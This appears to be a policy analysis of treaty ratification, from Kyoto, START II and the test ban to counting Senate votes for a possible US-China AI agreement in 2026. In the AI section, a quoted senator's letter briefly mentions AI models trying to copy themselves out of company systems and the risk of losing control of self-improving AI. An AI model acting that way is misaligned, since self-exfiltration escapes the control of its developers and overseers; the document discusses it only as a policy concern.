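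The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked how well the new rules were working. According to its *International Commitments* (2026), the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments in the 18 months from October 2023. Hollis counts 88 of them as non-binding. The department reported 90 of the 311 late, and Congress learned of one agreement almost five months after it was concluded. GAO estimated that the department published about 86 percent of the texts it had to publish, but only 53 percent by the deadline.

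The department gave the same general statement about the president's constitutional powers for every non-binding instrument, and it did not ask other agencies what authority they had relied on. It also could not be sure that agencies had told it about everything. It accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations. Hollis thinks reporting has become worse since the audit period, and mentions that Lawfare, for which he was writing, has sued the government over unpublished agreements.

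Even perfect reporting would not let Congress reject an agreement. Until 1983, some statutes let one or both houses cancel an executive action, but the Supreme Court ruled such "legislative vetoes" unconstitutional. Congress has twice, in 1988–89 and 2005–07, cut off money for agreements the department had not reported, but the money resumed as soon as the department sent the text. Nixon proposes making the cut-off automatic, so that Congress would have to vote to lift it. She also suggests requiring more agreements to wait a set period after Congress receives them. This would give opponents time to act, though they would still need enough votes to pass a law.

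Some senators want to stop presidents from joining climate agreements without the Senate's consent, as Obama and Biden did. On January 28, 2026, John Barrasso of Wyoming introduced the *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would treat any agreement to enter or re-enter an international climate agreement, including the Paris Agreement, as a treaty that needs the Senate's consent. It would also bar federal spending to carry out a climate agreement that the Senate has not approved. The bill does not define "international climate agreement", so it is unclear whether it would cover looser pledges such as those on methane. Its clause on re-entry seems aimed at presidents who would rather not ask the Senate again, and would make it harder for them to rely on the consent it gave in 1992.

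The American Institute of Physics tracking page *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) lists 23 co-sponsors, all Republicans, and no action since the bill's introduction. The bill would normally need 60 senators to end debate, and Republicans hold 53 seats. If it became law, 34 senators could keep the United States out of the Paris Agreement whoever was president, and repealing the law would take another act of Congress.

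## Bringing the other countries in: ratification abroad and entry-into-force rules

Legislatures other than the US Senate have also stopped signed treaties. Russia's lower house, the State Duma, held up the START II arms treaty for almost five years and then approved it on conditions that the United States never met.

### How the Duma held up START II

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry more than one. The Senate approved it in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4.

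Yeltsin submitted the treaty to the Duma in June 1995, and his Communist and nationalist opponents did well in that December's election. They objected partly on military grounds. Missiles with several warheads were the core of Russia's arsenal, and Russia would have had to build many new single-warhead missiles to reach the number the treaty allowed. Many deputies also resented NATO's expansion. Duma leaders postponed a vote in December 1998, after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and again the next spring, after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

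The delay brought Russia better terms, as the Schelling conjecture would predict. In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to move the deadline for dismantling missiles from 2003 to the end of 2007. It also signed agreements on how the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would apply to newer defences and to the Soviet Union's successor states. But these concessions needed the Senate's approval too, and Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was hostile to the ABM agreements.

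The Duma approved START II on April 14, 2000, by 288 votes to 131, after an election had produced a friendlier chamber and Vladimir Putin had just won the presidency. It barred Russia from exchanging instruments of ratification until the United States had ratified the 1997 agreements, which Clinton never submitted to the Senate.

Helms had also held up the test ban treaty over these ABM changes, so each legislature had been waiting for the other. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

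Both legislatures voted for START II by wide margins, but the Senate had approved the 1993 treaty and the Duma wanted it with the 1997 changes. Putnam's rule that both sides must ratify an identical text explains why the treaty never entered into force.

### How many refusals a treaty can survive

A treaty between two countries fails if either refuses to ratify it. The negotiators of a larger treaty can decide how many countries may refuse without keeping it from taking effect, and they have chosen very different rules.

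| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Who could block it alone | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two thirds of 1986 consumption of the chemicals | A state or bloc with more than a third of consumption | 1987 | 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | Nobody | 1993 | 1997 |
| Test Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Each of the 44 | 1996 | Not yet |
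| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrial countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | At first, nobody | 1998 | 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55 percent of world emissions | Nobody | 2016 | 2016 |

A low ratification threshold lets a treaty take effect without the reluctant countries, which can change what they lose by staying out, as it did for the United States with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

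A high threshold protects the countries that ratify early. None of them is bound until its rivals are, so a legislature can approve the treaty without fearing that its country will disarm, or burden its industry, alone. But a high threshold also makes the treaty much less likely to take effect. If each of 44 states independently had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 41 percent. Decisions are usually not independent, and one refusal can cause others. Pakistan has said that it will not sign the test ban before India does, and Egypt links its ratification to Israel's nuclear status.

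### What Russia gained from the Kyoto Protocol

Kyoto's negotiators designed an emissions threshold that could be met even if any one country refused to ratify. The United States had produced 36.1 percent of the industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, which left the others with 63.9 percent, above the required 55. After George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, Russia's 17.4 percent became indispensable, because the others could reach only 46.5 percent without it. Without Japan's 8.5 percent, the remaining countries, including Russia, could still reach 55.4 percent. Iceland's ratification in May 2002 brought the protocol to the required 55 states, leaving only the emissions condition unmet.

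Russia had already done well in 1997. Its target allowed it to return to its 1990 emissions, although they had fallen by 28 percent as Soviet industry collapsed, so it expected to have allowances to sell. Its position improved further after the United States left. McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, an article published in 2012, describe what it obtained:

- At a conference in Marrakesh in 2001, other governments nearly doubled the credit it received for managing its forests, which raised its effective target to 105 percent of 1990 emissions.
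- In 2004 the European Union dropped its objections to Russia's membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it could have blocked indefinitely. It had been demanding that Russia raise its domestic gas prices to world levels.
- In June 2005, a few months after the protocol entered into force, Denmark agreed to invest 20 million euros in two Russian power plants in return for emission credits.

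McLean and Stone point out that higher gas prices would have cut Russia's emissions far more than joining the protocol did. The gains also came later than the bargain suggests, since Russia did not enter the WTO until 2012.

Prominent Russians opposed ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. The president of the Academy of Sciences wrote to Putin that it lacked a scientific basis, and Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, compared it to fascism. But there was no serious risk that the Duma would defy Putin, whose party held a majority. In June 2004 a leading member of that party reported Putin's private view that Russia would probably have to ratify eventually, "but neither soon, nor quickly". Once Putin gave his support, the Duma approved the protocol on October 22, 2004, by 334 votes to 73, and the upper house followed within five days. The protocol entered into force in February 2005.

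The Duma, which had obstructed Yeltsin for years, therefore took no part in deciding when Putin would ratify. Russia's bargaining power came from the 55 percent rule and Putin's willingness to wait. A country in that position can demand more concessions even without domestic opposition, so it is easy to mistake for one whose government is constrained at home.

### Did ratification shape the Kyoto bargain?

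McLean (Texas A&M University) and Stone (University of Rochester) tested whether the two-level game explains the Kyoto Protocol as a whole. Kyoto suits this test because each industrial country received a numerical target. If the simple version of the theory holds, governments that expected difficulty ratifying at home should have received looser targets, and governments with looser targets should have ratified sooner.

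They measured each target as the difference between a country's allowed emissions and its projected emissions in 2010. They then estimated how quickly countries ratified between 1997 and 2003, using factors such as population, national income, the type of government, the strength of the opposition and the date of the next election. To represent what negotiators could have expected in 1997, they forecast ratification from information available at the time. They tested whether this forecast explained the targets of 133 countries.

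Countries that expected a harder time ratifying did not receive looser targets, and how loose a country's target was did not affect how soon it ratified. Domestic politics did affect timing. Among the countries with targets, parliamentary systems ratified sooner than presidential ones, and countries ratified later when a single opposition party controlled the lower house or the right was in government.

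Belonging to the European Union or applying to join it explained much more. In the full sample, the Union's 15 members were nearly three times as likely to ratify at any given time as otherwise similar countries, and applicant countries were two and a half to three times as likely. The master's thesis *Pushing and Pulling* records that the Union and its member states all ratified on the same day in May 2002.

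McLean and Stone argue that European governments deliberately give up some control at home to gain influence abroad. Once the governments have agreed on a position, a national parliament has little chance of reopening it. The pressure is strongest on countries applying to join, because the Union can still exclude them. Poland had secured a Kyoto target that let it emit 15.5 percent more than in 1990, and the forest credits raised this to 17.4 percent. But as an applicant it had to ratify every environmental treaty to which the Union was a party, and it ratified Kyoto in December 2002. The European Commission later made it cut its planned allowances for 2005 to 2007 by 16.5 percent, over the protests of Polish companies.

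The results are good evidence that a difficult parliament doesn't reliably bring a government better terms, but weaker evidence that ratification never mattered to the bargaining. Only 36 countries took on targets, and 27 of those were EU members or applicants, which left only nine others in which an effect could show up. The finding that applicants accepted harsher targets also depends on a narrow comparison. All the applicants with targets were former communist countries, and almost the only other former communist countries with targets were Russia and Ukraine, whose targets were unusually generous.

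Some of what McLean and Stone found also fits Putnam's framework. He expected governments to change what is acceptable at home by linking an agreement to something else, as the European Union did with membership for Poland and trade for Russia. But the study undermines the assumption that negotiators work out what each country could ratify and fit the agreement to it. Hovi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the United States. McLean and Stone think domestic politics was decisive there because the United States was one of the few countries powerful enough to resist European pressure.

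### The test ban's 44 states

The Test Ban Treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. The list consists of the states that had nuclear research or power reactors during the negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, an article from a disarmament group. The news agency AP reported on August 31, 2026, that nine of them were missing:

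- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

Tonga's ratification in July 2026 raised the total to 179 states, but it brought the treaty no closer to taking effect because Tonga is not on the list of states that must ratify.

India objected to the treaty before anyone could sign it. Its government wanted the nuclear powers to commit themselves to disarm by a fixed date. It argued that a ban on explosions alone would let them go on improving their weapons with computer simulations and subcritical experiments, while countries without such techniques fell behind. It also had to consider China and Pakistan. And it resented being on the list of countries that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, which it regarded as an attempt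 to pressure it into joining.

The treaty's negotiators in Geneva worked by consensus, and India withheld its consent, so the talks ended on August 9, 1996, without a unanimous text. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote a month later. IPPNW, the international physicians' movement against nuclear war, calls this an unusual ending in *30 years later* (2026). India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and then declared a moratorium. That September its prime minister told the General Assembly that India would not stand in the way of the treaty's entry into force, but a year later the US Senate rejected the treaty, which removed much of the pressure on India to sign.

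The states that wanted the long list included three nuclear powers, Russia, China and Britain, which did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Grigory Berdennikov, who led the Russian delegation, said in September 2026 that the treaty was not in force because of Russia's position on the ratification conditions, according to Lenta.ru's *Посол России раскрыл причину невступления в силу договора о запрете ядерных испытаний* (2026). Two weeks later the Russian foreign ministry gave its official view that the treaty's prospects were unclear because of the positions of several countries, including the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД оценил перспективы вступления в силу запрета на ядерные испытания* (2026). Both accounts can be true. The American refusal keeps the treaty from taking effect only because the negotiators gave every state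 on the list a veto, and eight others would still have to ratify even if the United States did.

Russia took less than a month to revoke its own ratification. Both houses of parliament voted for this unanimously in October 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and Putin signed the law in early November. The stated reason was to put Russia in the same position as the United States. During Trump's first term the American government had said that it would not seek ratification, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* notes that the Biden administration reversed this on paper but changed nothing in practice. Russia remains a signatory, and Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that it has said it will not test nuclear weapons as long as the United States doesn't.

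Revoking its ratification had few consequences for Russia because the test ban treaty was not yet binding on anyone. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to use its withdrawal clause, which requires six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify leaving. The revocation reduced the number of listed states that had ratified from 36 to 35. A high threshold for entry into force therefore lets states that ratify early back out easily until the last required states ratify.

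Although the test-ban treaty is not yet in force, a preparatory commission in Vienna has brought more than 90 percent of the planned 337 monitoring facilities into service, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. An article published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggested that if the five original nuclear powers all ratified the treaty, they might bring it into force provisionally, including its on-site inspections. This would bypass the list of states that must ratify, but it would need the consent of the United States, China and now Russia.

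### The Japanese navy and the London treaty of 1930

A government may need someone's consent to ratify a treaty even when no vote decides the matter. Putnam's example is the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited the warships of Japan, Britain and the United States.

Japan's naval staff had demanded heavy cruisers equal to 70 percent of the American total. The compromise gave Japan about 60 percent on paper, but the Americans agreed to build slowly enough to keep the actual ratio higher for several years. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted it over the objections of the chief of the naval staff, Kanji Kato. Opponents argued that the emperor commanded the navy directly, so civilians could not set the size of the fleet without the staff's agreement.

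Hamaguchi had a large majority in the elected house, but ratification depended mostly on the navy's senior officers and the Privy Council, a body of unelected advisers to the emperor. The officers accepted the treaty after the government promised new ships and aircraft in categories it did not limit, much as American presidents have won support for arms treaties by spending on other weapons. The Privy Council approved the treaty in October 1930.

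Opposition to the treaty continued after its approval. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi that November, and he died the following year. Officers who had supported the treaty lost influence in the navy, and Japan left the naval limitation system in 1936. Putnam suggests counting different kinds of power in a common unit, as if they were votes, but the navy's power in 1930 is hard to express that way because it did not defeat the treaty but made any renewal very unlikely.

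### How China ratifies treaties

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that meets roughly every two months, decides whether to ratify treaties. The treaties that must go to the committee under a 1990 law include political treaties such as those on peace and friendship, treaties on borders and extradition, and any treaty that conflicts with Chinese law. The foreign ministry, usually with the other ministries concerned, submits the text to the State Council, China's cabinet, which refers it to the Standing Committee. If the committee votes in favour, the president ratifies the treaty. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself.

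The Standing Committee is very unlikely to vote against the government, because the Communist Party's leaders will already have settled the matter. In August 2000 the committee approved China's entry into the WTO more than a year before negotiators had finished the terms. It can act quickly when the leadership wants it to. In September 2016 it ratified the Paris Agreement on the day Xi Jinping and Barack Obama formally joined it together. The committee attaches reservations to some agreements, often to keep disputes out of international courts, but these also reflect the government's position.

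The obstacles come earlier and are mostly hidden from outsiders. The ministries that would have to carry out a treaty help prepare it, and one that objects can ask for more study. As a result, a treaty may never reach the Standing Committee, or may stay there without a vote. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, not the State Council. The Party leader normally heads the commission, so the foreign ministry cannot overrule the armed forces, and an arms treaty needs the leader's personal attention.

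The test ban is the best-known case. China kept testing during the negotiations, carrying out its last acknowledged test in July 1996, and until that June it insisted on an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Its weapons laboratories and military had reason to resist a ban, since China had tested 45 times and the United States more than 1,000. The leadership signed anyway, apparently to keep China from being blamed for wrecking the treaty.

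The government has since said that it supports the treaty and its early entry into force, and that it has submitted the text to the National People's Congress. In more than 25 years it has not given a date for a vote. Its explanation is procedural, but procedure cannot be the real reason for the delay, because the Standing Committee does not refuse what the leadership wants. The same article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes an analyst who thought China was likely to ratify if the United States did. That fits China's interest in not being bound before a rival with far more test data, but it is an outsider's inference, and the Chinese government has not promised to follow a US ratification.

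Outsiders can count the senators for and against a treaty, and in 1930 they could read the Japanese naval staff's objections in the newspapers. When China is publicly silent about a treaty, the reason could be that the military has a veto, that the leadership is waiting for Washington, or that no senior official has thought the treaty worth a decision.

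## Counting the support for an AI agreement in Washington and Beijing

A binding agreement on advanced AI would need both the United States and China, because their companies build the most capable systems. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and their governments discussed AI each time, but by December neither had published a binding commitment on AI. Senators therefore have no text to judge, so a vote count has to start from what the president, the senators and the affected industries have said they want.

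### What the two governments have agreed so far

Official talks on AI resumed in May, when Trump visited Beijing. Four days before Xi's return visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *Politico*'s reporting. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

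Late on September 25, however, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

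The channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA (2026). Senior officials were contacting one another directly instead. Bessent planned to use the next summit to work out how the two countries would warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general account, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human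 control".

Bessent described the promise in two ways, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. If an officer launched a swarm of drones that then chose their own targets, that would satisfy the second version but probably violate the first. Neither government has explained how human oversight would work or be monitored, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

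Leaders can bind their countries orally under international law, but there is no sign that Trump and Xi meant to. The promise, the dialogue and the channel all look like political commitments, so either government could drop them at once.

### The president's conditions

Only Trump can submit a treaty to the Senate, so the count starts with his preferences. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a global body to govern AI and would not stifle a technology he expected to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

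He was more open to rules after Shenzhen. According to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026), he said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that were "going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

These statements are compatible. Trump objects to an international regulator and to anything that slows American companies much, but he might accept modest rules that he personally negotiates with Xi. His economic condition resembles the one the Senate set in 1997, when it ruled out any climate treaty that would cause "serious harm to the economy". The two conditions share a weakness, since nobody can estimate the cost of an agreement before there is a text.

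Bessent made a similar distinction when he told CNBC that the military promise had nothing to do with competition, in which the United States "must stay ahead". He also blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. By that reasoning, a limit on developing the most advanced models would weaken the country's defences as well as its economy.

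### What members of Congress have asked for

Seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump on September 23, the day before he was due to meet Xi in Washington. They asked for a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development to keep AI from being used for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signatories included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren, Tammy Duckworth and Ben Ray Luján.

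In the letter, quoted at length in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, the senators called for "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agree to. They cited the arms agreements with the Soviet Union as proof that rivals can check on each other. They did not want talks with China to delay safeguards at home, and they admitted that they did not know how consistently China applied its existing testing rules.

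Other members of Congress wanted less. Twenty-nine House Democrats asked for shared standards and "red lines", a crisis channel, work on the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between researchers, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu asked only for a Chinese promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. The American defence act for 2025 already contains that principle, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control*, and Xi affirmed it with Joe Biden in November 2024.

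Some Republicans have shown interest too. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group co-chaired by Republican Brian Fitzpatrick and Democrat Tom Suozzi, wrote to Trump asking for more coordination with China on testing and reporting incidents, and for clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump and Xi to make a treaty. But House members do not vote on treaties, and an opinion article is weak evidence of what Republican senators think.

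Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, has set out the case against an ambitious agreement. He wrote to the administration in May, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown advanced cyber capabilities. In the letter, published as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he gave these reasons:

- China has a long history of deception and of breaking its international commitments.
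- Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to monitor than compliance with nuclear agreements, which America's adversaries have often broken anyway.
- The United States must be first to build AI that is better than people at AI research, because such systems could then improve themselves rapidly.

Banks did, however, write that it was unresolved whether people could keep powerful AI systems under control, and he asked whether the government should require companies to report certain incidents, such as a model trying to copy itself out of their systems. He did not object to AI being on the agenda for the May summit. His test for raising a policy with China was whether the United States would want to adopt it alone, even knowing that China might cheat.

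The table sets out possible agreements from the least to the most demanding.

| Possible agreement | Support on record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments; 29 House Democrats | Not operating in mid-November, and no definition of an incident |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Markey and Lieu; a principle in existing American law | Hard to check |
| Human control of major military actions | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | No written text |
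| Common rules for testing advanced models | The 17 senators; Problem Solvers Caucus, which asked for coordination on testing | Trump wants only "moderate" rules |
| Mutual slowdown or pause | The 17 senators, as something to consider | Trump refuses to stifle AI; Banks opposes deals modelled on arms control |

Banks's test probably allows the first two, and perhaps common testing rules if the United States would adopt them anyway. A pause fails the test because nobody who wants to stay ahead of China would pause alone. The test would also rule out most arms control, because arms limits are usually worth accepting only if the other side accepts them too.

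### Sixty-seven votes in the new Senate

Democrats won the Senate on November 3, 2026, and will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44 when the new Congress meets in January 2027 (CBS News, 2026). The 56 include two senators who sit with the Democrats without belonging to the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

If every Democrat voted in favour, a treaty would need 11 of the 44 Republicans to reach 67 votes, down from 20 of 53 in the outgoing Senate. Winning 11 is plausible by past standards, since 13 Republicans voted for the New START arms treaty in 2010 and 21 for the Kigali Amendment in 2022, though only four voted for the test ban in 1999.

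But the elections also removed some of the Republicans who would have been easiest to win over. Financial Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) lists Susan Collins of Maine, who voted for New START, among those who lost. The remaining Republicans mostly represent safer states, so the eleventh most persuadable of them may be harder to win over than the seat count suggests.

Assuming that all 56 Democrats would vote yes is also generous. Only 17 have signed the letter, which leaves 50 more votes to find, plus one for each signatory who leaves the Senate in January. The senators who did not sign are not necessarily opposed, but signing a letter to a president of the other party is easy, and asking him to "consider" a pause does not commit a senator to vote for one. The Democrats' unanimous letter about the test ban in 1999 was no guide to its chances either.

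The answer also depends on who asks for the votes.

| Assumption | Votes secured | Still needed for 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 17 signatories vote yes | 17 | 50 |
| All 44 Republicans follow Trump, and no Democrats do | 44 | 23 |
| All Republicans and the 17 signatories vote yes | 61 | 6 |
| All 56 Democrats vote yes, and no Republicans do | 56 | 11 |
| 50 Democrats vote yes, and no Republicans do | 50 | 17 |

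Kreps and colleagues' ratification premium implies that if Trump submitted a treaty, he would probably have to concede less to Republican senators than a Democratic president would. Democrats would be harder for him to win over, because they might not want to give him a success or might suspect that he had offered China something in return for the agreement. A Democratic president after January 2029 would instead have difficulty with Republicans, and would face a Senate that had been through another election.

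A Democratic majority removes one obstacle that the test ban faced, because a Democrat will chair the Foreign Relations Committee and a hostile Republican can't keep a treaty there as Jesse Helms did. Van Hollen and Duckworth, who both signed the letter, were on the committee when they commented on the Beijing summit in a statement by its Democrats. But if Trump sent a weak treaty, 51 Democrats could add conditions to strengthen it, which might lose the Republicans it needed.

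Congress could instead approve an agreement by ordinary law. Ending Senate debate on the bill would take 60 votes, so four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. The House will also have a Democratic majority. But the president would still have to negotiate the agreement and sign the bill, and overriding his veto would again take 67 senators.

### What each side thinks it would lose without an agreement

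Supporters of an AI agreement expect that having no agreement would be dangerous. The House Democrats' letter mentions pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure, and argues that the consequences of misuse can spread beyond the country that trained a model. It also notes that the United States and China lack a reliable way to tell each other about such risks.

Trump and Banks see less danger in going without an agreement, or more danger in accepting one. Trump believes the United States is leading "by a lot" and that "whoever wins SI wins". Banks thinks the worst outcome would be China building AI that can improve itself first. He shares some of the Democrats' fears about losing control of AI, but most of his proposed remedies are domestic.

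The more a senator fears an unrestricted race, the less confident she needs to be that China will comply before she votes for an agreement. Suppose she values a limit that both countries keep at 10, no agreement at 0, and a limit that only the United States keeps at −20. If she thinks the chance that China will comply is *p*, the agreement is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) to her, and she will vote for it only if *p* is above two thirds. If she then comes to expect serious accidents in an unrestricted race and lowers her value for no agreement to −10, she will vote for it if *p* is above one third.

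Verification can change her vote in two ways. If cheating is likely to be discovered, China is less likely to cheat, so *p* rises. If the United States would discover cheating early and could resume development quickly, the loss from China's cheating falls. If that loss fell from 20 to 5, she would need only a one in three chance of compliance to vote yes, even if she valued having no agreement at 0. Banks in effect refuses to rely on either of these. He asks whether the policy would be worth having if China cheated, and in this example it would not be, whatever the value of *p*.

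The argument about the American lead is less clear-cut than the one about verification. A country that is far ahead has more to lose from stopping, but it can also better withstand a short delay if it discovers cheating. A country only slightly ahead could lose its position during a pause if the other side secretly carried on. So two people who agree that the lead is large can reasonably disagree about whether to give up some of it for safety.

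The strength of the economic objection depends on what an agreement would limit. Rules on reporting incidents or keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons would cost companies little, but a pause in developing the most advanced models could cost them a great deal, especially if investors had already paid for data centres to train those models. Trump has mentioned trillions of dollars, but that figure does not correspond to any particular proposal.

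### Hawks and doves in both parties

Many Democrats have taken a harder line than Trump on selling computer chips to China, so the parties do not divide neatly into hawks, who want to compete with China, and doves, who want to make agreements with it. In August 2025 six Democratic senators, including Warren, asked him not to let Nvidia and AMD pay a fee to sell advanced AI chips to China, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). Warren also signed the September 2026 letter. The two positions are consistent, because a senator can want to keep China behind and still want both countries to accept safety rules.

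Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has called for tighter limits on China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment. In August 2026, five other Democrats, including Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, objected to the administration's unpredictable oversight of advanced models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reports their worry that this unpredictability could help Chinese alternatives win wider acceptance. An agreement that seemed to help Chinese companies could lose the votes of senators like these.

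Chip controls make it harder to win support for an agreement in both Washington and Beijing. A president might offer tougher controls as a side payment to win over a sceptical Republican, but they would directly hurt China. Barack Obama's promise to spend more on American warheads, by contrast, did not stop Russia from ratifying New START. Looser chip controls might bring China closer to an agreement but would probably lose votes in both American parties.

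### Developers, chip makers and the armed forces

AI developers' warnings have influenced the debate in Congress. The House Democrats' letter of September 18 cited researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who had said AI could endanger humanity without guardrails. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for international cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed that companies needed to pace development. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of systems far more capable than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

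These statements don't yet amount to an industry campaign for a treaty. AI developers face much weaker pressure from domestic rules than CFC producers did in the 1980s, because the federal government's review of new models before release is voluntary. If Congress made the review mandatory, developers would have a stronger reason to want Chinese competitors to follow similar rules.

In 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have made companies offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to countries such as China. According to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025), the chip maker Nvidia called this an attempt to "solve a problem that does not exist", and the House version of the bill had no such provision. An AI agreement could help Nvidia by making sales to China less controversial, or hurt it by limiting how much computing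 power companies may use. Nvidia's position would probably depend on the agreement's terms, as the chemical industry's did.

On September 30 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The command need not conflict with the promise Bessent reported, if that promise only requires a person to decide to start a major operation. A rule covering every military decision would limit the command much more, and senators on the Armed Services Committee would want to hear what the command's officers thought of it. Mark Kelly, a Democrat on that committee, introduced two bills in June to protect human judgement as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them.

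A defence specialist who vouched for a treaty could therefore matter as much as Sam Nunn did for the SALT II arms treaty. Banks could play that role, because he takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously and has said which agreements he would consider and why he would reject a broad one. Supporters would learn more about whether 11 Republicans would vote for a treaty by asking several senators like him about a specific text than by collecting more Democratic signatures.

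### Voters

Public opinion has so far given senators little reason to treat an AI agreement as urgent. According to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026), the AP's poll of midterm voters found that the cost of living and government corruption were among their top concerns, and that 70 percent wanted Congress to check the Trump administration. That last finding doesn't concern AI, and Democrats can't read it as a mandate for a treaty that Trump would have to negotiate.

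A poll about AI would need careful wording. Many people might support "international rules for AI" but oppose a pause if they were told that China might ignore it or that some American jobs depended on continued development. How much voters care also matters, because a senator who votes against a popular treaty has little to fear if voters care more about petrol prices. Opponents of the test ban treaty judged in 1999 that they had little to fear from voting against it, even though it was popular.

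### What is known about China's preferences

China's leaders have endorsed AI safety in general terms and approved the dialogue and the incident channel, but they have not publicly committed to a binding limit on developing advanced models. Xi's remark in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control is consistent with support for either a binding treaty or a nonbinding declaration.

China also objects to how the United States organizes its allies. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that AI should benefit everyone and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups. If an agreement required China to accept limits while the United States and its allies kept it from buying the best chips, the agreement would face an objection like India's to the test ban,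 that it would lock in the leaders' advantage.

But Beijing could have reasons to support or oppose an agreement. A pause that held back American companies would give Chinese ones time to close some of the gap, while a freeze on everyone's capabilities would leave China behind. Access to chips might make a freeze more attractive, but the older chips that Washington already allows may not be enough. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He was describing a rival's choices to an American audience, so his explanation needs checking against other evidence.

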